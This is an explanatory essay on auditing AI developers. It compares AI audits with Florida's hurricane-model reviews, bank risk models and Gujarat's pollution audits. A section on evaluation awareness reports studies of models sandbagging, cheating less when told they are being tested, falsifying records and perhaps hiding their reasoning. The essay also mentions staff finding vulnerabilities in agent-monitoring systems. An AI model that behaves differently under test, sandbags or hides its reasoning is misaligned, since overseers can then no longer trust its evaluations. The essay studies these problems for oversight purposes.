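Insurers could encourage audits by refusing to cover AI developers that haven't had one, or by charging them more. The AI Underwriting Company helps fund AVERI, so at least one company in the insurance business seems interested. Insurers could also collect data on claims for ordinary losses, such as customer records deleted by a faulty AI agent, and learn which safeguards reduce them.

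Catastrophes are different because an insurer doesn't pay for the whole loss. Suppose a policy pays at most $100 million, and the developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that exceeds that limit. The insurer's expected loss is $100,000 a year, whether the disaster would do $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. An audit that halved the chance would save the insurer $50,000 a year, probably less than the audit would cost.

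## What does secrecy stop auditors and the public from checking?

A company may keep information secret because a competitor could copy it, a criminal could misuse it, or it would make the company look bad. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, but a company may be able to use a rule that protects trade secrets to withhold embarrassing information too.

Florida's definition of a trade secret depends on economic value, so it might cover a chart showing that a model's damage equation badly underestimated losses in a recent hurricane. A rival couldn't copy the model from the chart, but it could show the chart to the modeling company's customers. The company can remove the chart from the experts' public report without asking a court, even though a court might not accept it as a trade secret.

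Security is a better reason for secrecy in AI, because stolen weights could do harm no matter who held them. Auditors who hold secrets are also targets. METR's *Updates* describes two incidents in 2026 in which attackers stole a key to some public AI models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But a description of a weak monitoring system would both help an attacker and embarrass the developer, so someone who sees only a blacked-out passage can't tell which worried the company more.

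METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a rare account of what redactions hide. Anthropic had removed five passages from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR read all five and found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The label "commercially sensitive" could cover many embarrassing facts, but these redactions probably did little harm, because METR thought the public would have learned little more about the risk from the missing passages.

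Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts. Anthropic, for example, itself disclosed the lapse covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But unflattering facts can also go unpublished without any redaction. METR acknowledges leaving some unflattering claims out of its report on four developers because the claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

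### What auditors miss even when they see the secrets

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they can't tell when a company has left a fact out. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and learned that a scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic had done a basic check of those environments by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also said that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and had probably made the model look too capable. This made METR less worried about the model but more worried that other tests had similar problems. METR could publish both facts, but it didn't review whether Anthropic's report should have included everything Anthropic had shared with it privately.

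Florida's closed meeting also excludes anything that a modeling company's contracts with other companies forbid it to disclose. If an insurer supplied claims data on the condition that only the experts could see them, the Commission's members would have to vote without seeing evidence that could be central to the damage equations. The modeling company negotiates these contracts, so it has some control over what the members can see. The Commission could reduce the problem by requiring new contracts to allow disclosure in closed meetings.

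AI developers also license confidential information from others. Martinez points out that California's SB 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, so a nondisclosure agreement could conflict with what they must tell the state.

Outsiders also can't repeat a confidential review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

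The estimate depended on the method. On one measure based on benchmark scores, METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, while other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Researchers who doubted such a guess could normally reanalyze the evidence, but because of Anthropic's redactions, a second team would need several months and the company's permission.

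Even auditors may be unable to apply what they learn at one company to their work at another. METR (2026) describes its precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which model it is. Except in official communications, staff should avoid general remarks, such as saying that no company has a model that can do a certain task, because people might infer confidential information from them.

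These precautions make leaks less likely, but they could also keep one developer from hearing about a flaw found at another. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI had also found new vulnerabilities. If the two systems shared a flaw, OpenAI might have had to wait seven months to learn about it. METR's public reports help, but the details another developer needs to fix a flaw are often the same ones an attacker needs to exploit it.

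Florida has a partial solution. The experts can't share one company's secrets with another, but they visit several companies and learn which mistakes to look for. If a mistake is common, the Commission can write a standard against it for all companies, though that can take two years.

### What AI developers may redact

According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 lets developers redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

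The public can't see everything the state receives. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Officials may share them with lawmakers and other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

The state attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins. SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex. Under SB 53, a researcher who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing would probably have to persuade the attorney general to investigate, without knowing what the redacted text contains.

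When developers voluntarily let outsiders review them, the contract determines what the developers can withhold, and the terms vary widely. METR (2025) saw Anthropic's first sabotage report with and without redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. A year later, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment evidence. For the November 2026 review of automated AI research, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

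METR's report on four developers had looser disclosure terms. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to the risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any other company started and then left.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

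### Inspecting a secret without taking it away

The simplest way to inspect secrets without copying them is to work in the company's offices, as Florida's experts do for a few days and METR did for eleven weeks. METR's team could study internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. These visits let auditors ask follow-up questions, but everyone else still has to trust the auditors' account of what they saw.

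Auditors could also query a protected database remotely and receive only totals or averages. The company would have to limit the questions, because several harmless answers can together reveal a secret. Suppose 100 insurance claims average $20,000, and the average without one particular claim is $19,800. Anyone with both figures can work out that the missing claim was

100 × $20,000 − 99 × $19,800 = $39,800.

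Secure hardware can test an AI model without the developer seeing the auditor's questions or the auditor seeing the model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a sealed, encrypted section of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions. The hardware runs the test and releases only the overall result. It also signs a record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, so users can later check that they are getting the model that was tested.

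The prototype worked on a small scale. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (weights) on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced fewer than 2 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the uncompressed model's $0.12. Compression probably also affected the results. The compressed model answered 51% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, and the full model 59%, so an audit of one wouldn't exactly describe the other.

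Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, though large models would still need more than one chip. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the systems could leak them.

Cryptography can show that a company is using the model it promised to use, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. A company first makes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model, and can then prove mathematically that a particular answer came from it. If auditors had tested the committed model, they could detect a later substitution.

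FlashProve works on a much larger model than the hardware prototype does. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system can prove 110 tokens a second on one advanced chip for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

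Proving every answer would take far too much computation, but an audit needs only a sample. Suppose a company secretly uses a different model for 1% of its answers. An auditor could pick 300 answers at random after the company has given them and demand a proof of each. The chance of missing the substitution would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 110 tokens a second, proving 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 45 minutes. A larger model would take longer, and Llama 4 Maverick is easier than some models because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

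Such a proof identifies the model but doesn't show that it is safe. By itself, it also wouldn't show whether the company had switched off a separate filter or what it was doing with other models internally, so auditors would still need to visit.

### Would more openness reveal more?

Making everything public could leave auditors with less to examine. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology found that modeling companies would share their secrets in confidence but not in public meetings, where competitors were in the audience or could read the transcript.

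Publication could also discourage AI developers from looking for risks, as METR acknowledged in a 2025 note summarized by PulseAugur. A developer that must publish every worrying result can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. Regulators could prevent some of this by requiring certain tests, but they can't require tests for dangers nobody has thought of.

But confidentiality can also let a company give the public a more reassuring account than its own evidence supports. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97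 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This case supports confidential access, because METR found the discrepancy by reading the private report. But readers benefited only because METR could publish what it found, so auditors should be much more willing to accept secrecy about the evidence than about their conclusions.

The commercial argument for secrecy is also weaker for test results than for methods. If only one company publishes its errors, its rivals gain an advantage, but if every company must publish the same kinds of results, all of them face the same embarrassment. Florida already requires modeling companies to publish some comparisons of modeled and actual losses, and they still submit their models.

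### Remedies for too much secrecy

Someone outside the company could decide whether a redaction is justified. METR has done part of this for Anthropic's reports. It considers how much Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are right, whether the company's interests outweigh the public's, and whether the missing information affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but it had no power to make the company do so. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department that power.

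A good judge would ask the company who could use the information and how. A thief could use details of a security gap around a model's weights, but it is much harder to think of anyone who could use the fact that a scan failed on 4% of training environments.

When a passage must stay secret, the company should publish a summary of what it withheld and why. SB 53 requires something like this, but readers learn very little if the only reason given is "trade secret". The auditor could add which conclusions depend on the passage and whether the passage makes the risk look higher or lower. For example, readers could learn that confidential examples make a monitoring system look weaker, without learning how to evade it.

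Many secrets also become less sensitive with time. A developer can describe a security flaw once everyone affected has fixed it, and the training methods of a model that nobody uses anymore may be worth little to competitors. California could require developers to publish the unredacted documents when the five years are up, except for passages the state agreed were still dangerous, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Publication would come too late for people deciding whether to trust the model now, but a company would have less reason to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret if everyone could eventually read it.

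## How can a developer, or the AI model itself, game a review?

Gaming a review means improving the result without improving what reviewers want to measure. It doesn't require dishonesty. A modeler who keeps adjusting a program until it does well on the known tests may believe that every adjustment was an improvement, but the result will still mislead people.

### Tuning a hurricane model, or choosing one

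Florida publishes its tests in advance. A modeling company knows which ZIP Codes, sample houses and past hurricanes the forms will cover, so it could adjust its damage equations until those results look right. With enough adjustable numbers, it could match the losses from ten past storms exactly, but that match would not be evidence that the model could predict the losses from an eleventh.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has its experts watch the model run, partly to check that the company hasn't recalibrated it solely to get desirable results. But if the company tuned the model it sells, the live run will produce the same favorable results. Claims from a new hurricane are a better test, but Florida averages only 0.6 hurricanes a year.

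Insurers can game the system by choosing which accepted model to use, even though the law forbids them to adjust it. Suppose six accepted models give estimates for an insurer's houses that scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20%. The highest of six draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so an insurer that always filed the highest estimate would overstate its losses by about 25%. For the $300,000 example house, it would report a yearly expected loss of about $2,440 instead of $1,950. An insurer that wanted to look safer could pick the model with the lowest probable maximum loss.

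State Farm's estimate rose by 18% when it switched models in 2010, though that doesn't show why it switched. An insurer can have a good reason to prefer one model, such as better damage equations for the kind of building it covers. The regulator can compare a filing with the public model's results, and it could also ask for results from several accepted models. The cost of licensing them would fall hardest on small insurers.

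### What banks did with their own risk models

Banks have more room for gaming, because many build the models that determine how much capital they must hold. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, and a formula turns that estimate into a risk weight for the loan. At the basic international minimum of 8%, a €100 million portfolio requires €8 million of capital if its average risk weight is 100%, but only €4.8 million if the weight is 60%. Lower risk estimates let a bank lend more with the same capital.

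Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied Germany's introduction of the model-based approach in *The limits of model-based regulation*. Because the change came in stages, they could compare individual loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones. An earlier version of the paper reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates but significantly lower risk weights. Interest rates on these loans were also higher, which suggests that the banks knew they were riskier.

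Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. With an error that size, a bank that expected 150 defaults among 10,000 loans would get 200 to 250. They also found more underreporting at banks that gained more from it. The banks may have innocently fitted their models to good years and then had a bad one, but that wouldn't easily explain this pattern.

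Other researchers got around the problem of good and bad years by looking at syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. The banks all estimate the same probability of default, so their answers should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. The pattern held after they allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism. The less-capitalized banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests they contained less information. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, put the difference in default probability at up to one percentage point across a portfolio.

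Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found less sign of bias. Nine large US banks gave substantially different default probabilities for the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Both results could be right if most of the disagreement is noise and banks lower their estimates mainly when they are short of capital. Noise also makes a biased bank harder to spot, because one more low estimate won't look unusual.

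In a later review of the evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) see advantages in simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores the bank's risk estimates. A bank can't improve this ratio by changing its model. But the rule treats safe and risky loans alike, so a bank limited only by this rule has a reason to make riskier loans. AI regulators would face the same tradeoff if they required certain protections regardless of a developer's test results.

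### How an AI developer can improve its results

The best evidence on AI developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 17 points higher than another should win about 52% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and the team began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They had a grievance, but they also ran experiments that don't depend on it.

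To test the benefit of training on arena data, researchers trained versions of a model on the same total amount of material, with none, 30% or 70% of it from the arena. Going from none to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test whose results closely track the arena's, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions similar to the test's, without having the exact ones.

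Auditors can respond by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but the questions may not stay secret after their first use. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that runs its own model for the arena can collect every prompt the model receives. An auditor who tests a model over the internet gives the developer the questions in the same way. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the auditor may have trouble checking that it complies. Replacing hard tasks after every review is also expensive.

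Chatbot Arena also let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

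The scores for the identical entries had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a developer entered 27 identical models, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high, or two standard errors. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be real. If true quality varied as much as the random error, the best of the 27 scores would be about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead would disappear in a fresh test.

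Repeated attempts would be more dangerous in a safety review. If an unsafe model had a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submitted 27 equally unsafe versions would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.9²⁷) of getting at least one through.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions each developer can test at once, perhaps to three. An auditor could similarly register each version before testing it and list every attempt in the report. This wouldn't stop a developer from practicing on similar tests in private and submitting only the version that scores best. Retesting that version on new questions would remove any advantage from luck, but not the effect of training on similar material.

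When a test measures a dangerous ability, a developer may prefer a low score, and it can get one by making little effort to draw the ability out. It might give the model vague instructions, poor tools or a single attempt at each task. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, one attempt will usually fail. Ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 99% chance.

Developers want high scores when they advertise a model's coding ability, so an auditor could compare the tools and number of attempts behind those scores with what the developer used in its danger tests. It would be better for auditors to run the danger tests themselves, though the results would then depend on their skill and time.

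A developer could also submit a different model from the one it sells. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Sometimes the developer discloses the difference and has a good reason for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair describes risk tests on Mythos 5.1, so auditors would have to test Fable's safeguards separately.

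Cryptographic proof can confirm which weights produced an answer, but the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, tools or filters. The auditor would have to record all of these and check them again in the product on sale. Even if everything matches, the check covers only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also stresses this limit.

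### When a model recognizes the test

A hurricane model does the same calculation whether or not anyone is reviewing it, but an AI model may behave differently under review. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberately performing worse than it could, for instance by giving wrong answers in a test of dangerous knowledge. A model can recognize a test without sandbagging or changing its behavior in any other way.

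Developers may produce evaluation awareness without intending to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study from OpenAI done with Apollo Research, followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. During that stage, the share of safety-test samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers suspect that training rewards reasoning about how a task will be graded because it helps the model get high scores.

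They also tested for sandbagging by telling the model that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its release. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in that stage of training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it. In another version of the test, a score below the threshold would prevent release. The model reasoned more about being tested as training went on, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to score badly.

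Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal calculations reviewed each transcript from an automated behavior audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

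As cheema complains, the figures don't show how the choices changed. A model that recognizes a test could behave better, behave worse or just add a cautious remark, and how far people should trust the audit depends on which it does.

One independent experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then repeated it with one added sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. But if the result holds up, an auditor who saw only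 the 7% would badly underestimate how often the model cheats.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found the opposite gap. It examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and naming the wrong purpose pushed them in the opposite direction from naming the right one. The models with the biggest gaps guessed the purpose wrong most often.

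The two results may be easier to reconcile than they look. peralice's added sentence mentioned a test but also hinted that the test measured behavior, so the sentence may have had its effect by revealing the test's purpose. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes earlier research in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it. Auditors therefore can't correct for awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because they don't know which way the error goes until they measure it for that model and test.

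Counting how often a model mentions a test is also an unreliable way to measure how often it notices one. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model might have noticed fewer tests, or noticed as many and written about fewer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models, including through their written reasoning, are weakening.

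### Testing a model that may know it is being tested

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with real conversations between people and a recent model. The company removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each conversation, and has the new model continue it. Because the scenarios aren't invented, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

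Replaying conversations works well for finding common faults, but if a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, replaying 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing it at least once. Auditors can stage the rare situation instead, but then its appearance suggests a test. Suppose a model comes across plans for a serious crime in 1,000 tests and only ten times in real use. If it assumed every such discovery was a test, it would be right 99% of the time, however realistic the details were.

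To detect sandbagging, auditors can copy the reversed incentive in OpenAI's experiment by giving a model the same questions twice, once with a penalty for high scores and once with a penalty for low ones. If it scored 40% the first time and 60% the second, the lower score would be a poor measure of its ability. But a model that underperformed for a reason unrelated to the stated penalty might score 40% both times.

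Auditors can also examine a model's internals, as Anthropic did, but developers can spoil this evidence by training against it. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempted o3 to falsify records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in ability training and 0.7% at release. Over the same period, the share of samples in which it reasoned about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 was behaving well for good reasons or had learned not to write this reasoning down.

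Auditors should therefore ask which warning signs the developer used in training and keep some of their own secret for the review, as they would with some questions. They need access during development to do this properly. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encourages models to undermine attempts to control them, and whether reasoning relevant to this would be detectable. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks there reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and other bad behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

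Checks after release can show whether a test predicted the model's behavior. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between how its models behave in safety tests and in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. If a model cheats on 7% of test tasks but 30% of similar tasks after release, the auditor should stop relying on that test.

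Outside auditors would need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the records of real use, and these contain customers' private conversations. Rare behavior also takes a lot of reading to find. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01%, so finding ten cases would mean searching roughly 100,000 conversations. Developers can find and fix faults that cause small, frequent harms this way, but the check would come too late for a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears.

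## What keeps auditors independent of the companies they examine?

Auditors can come to favor the company they audit even if nobody bribes them. They may soften a report because the company pays their fee or could refuse to let them back in. They may also have friends at the company or hope to work there. Auditors who learned about a model mostly from the people who built it may share those people's blind spots, even if they have nothing to gain.

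A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. For example, paying auditors with public money doesn't help if they want a job at the company next year. The best evidence is about financial incentives and comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

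### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have needed a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. The original rules looked strict because the board certified auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

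But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings (called back-checks). In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

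The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't paying them. Replacing a few dishonest auditors would therefore not have fixed the old system.

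The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

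Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behavior in response to honest reports mainly when they expected the board to act on them.

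The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests they helped. But taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit, while an inaccurate auditor lost at most 17,500 in pay. On those averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have made up the numbers. Auditors may also have feared losing future work. Their reports had already improved in the first year, before the bonuses began.

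Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state on January 23, 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. A two-year trial can't show whether the improvement lasts, and the researchers warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

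### Florida's safeguards

Florida's hurricane modeling companies don't choose or pay their auditors either. Under the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Structure*, the State Board of Administration funds the review, and the state's Hurricane Catastrophe Fund provides the staff and covers expenses. The state also contracts with the experts on the Professional Team, so a company can't replace a strict expert with a more lenient one. However, Florida has no back-checks, in which someone independently repeats a sample of the team's work.

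The ban on direct contact among companies, experts and Commission members reduces opportunities for private lobbying. But in the closed meeting, members must ask the company, not the experts, about trade secrets, so a member who wants an independent explanation of a secret damage equation has to hear the company's explanation first.

Members must step aside if they have a "special" conflict of interest. A conflict is special if the member, a relative, a business associate or a principal who retains the member could directly gain or lose money from the vote. A gain that is "speculative, uncertain, or subject to many contingencies" doesn't count.

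The seat for an insurance company's actuary shows how much this leaves out. The actuary's employer might use a model that produces high loss costs. If the Commission accepts the model, the employer can request higher rates, but the regulator may refuse the request and customers may leave. The gain is probably too uncertain to count as a special conflict, so the actuary would have to vote. The Commission regards such general conflicts as "inherent", given the expertise it needs.

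The academic seats have a similar problem because they are reserved for faculty at Florida's state universities, some of which help build the public hurricane model. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Members* (2025) shows that in January 2025 the chair and the insurance finance expert both came from Florida State University, which contributes to the model. The Commission doesn't seem to have gone easy on the public model, which had more deficiencies than Verisk's that year. But members from these universities also vote on the private models that compete with it.

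The pool of experts is also small, with three meteorologists and two people in each of the other four fields in November 2025. If one of the two structural engineers left, the other might have to examine every company's damage equations. Experts who return to the same companies learn where to look for mistakes, but they also get to know the people whose work they judge.

Reviewers may even want to work for the companies they examine. BIOS's *The Risk Prediction Initiative*, about a program that connects insurers with climate researchers, describes reinsurers starting to hire ocean and climate scientists. Florida could make its experts wait a year or two before joining a company they had reviewed. With only two experts in most fields, though, the state might struggle to find people who would accept this.

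### Five empty seats

The Commission has also lost much of its own expertise. Its chair in January 2025 was a statistician, and its vice chair was the insurance industry's actuary. By May 22, their seats were empty, along with those for insurance finance, computer system design and meteorology, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025).

Florida's elected Chief Financial Officer appoints these five members, and their terms end with the officer's. The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported that the state had been without a Chief Financial Officer for several months and that five members had become ineligible to serve. The Commission voted on all six hurricane models that June without them.

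Florida had a new Chief Financial Officer by November 2025, but the seats were still vacant on August 25, 2026, according to the latest member list from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026). By then they had been empty for at least fifteen months. The officer's current term ends in January 2027, just as the Commission is due to discuss the new submissions, so anyone appointed before then would soon need to be reappointed.

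Seven members remain, exactly a quorum, and four votes are now enough to accept a model. If each member independently had a 5% chance of missing a vote, all seven would be available only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). With twelve members, the chance of having fewer than seven would be about 1 in 100,000. The real risk of missing a quorum is smaller than 30% because members can attend by telephone, but a single illness could still delay a vote.

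The loss of expertise may matter more. Of the 38 standards in the current round, 22 are meteorological, statistical or computer standards, and the Commission's seats for experts in those fields are all empty. Kayne Smith, an actuary from the state-backed insurer Citizens, chaired the committee on meteorological standards in October 2025, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Members without the relevant training have to rely more on the Professional Team and on the companies' own explanations.

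Companies didn't cause these vacancies, and the industry lost a seat too. But a public body can become dependent on the people it reviews just because officials leave its seats empty. The Legislature could prevent this by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by letting another official fill a seat that has been empty for ninety days.

### Whose interests win?

A government needs competent experts, but the more they know, the harder they are to control. Political scientists call this underlying problem the governor's dilemma, and Jessica Weinkle applies it to hurricane risk and insurance in *Experts, regulatory capture, and the "governor's dilemma"*.

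Weinkle is particularly suspicious of the financial industry's influence. In testimony to the US Senate's budget committee, she argued that climate scientists' activities are "not easily differentiated from the interests of the financial industry". She thinks conflicts of interest among researchers, advocacy groups and financial companies have kept implausible emissions scenarios in use. Her argument is about climate forecasts in general, but hurricane modeling has a similar conflict. Pielke pointed out that some of RMS's clients benefited when its forecasts put hurricane risk above the historical average.

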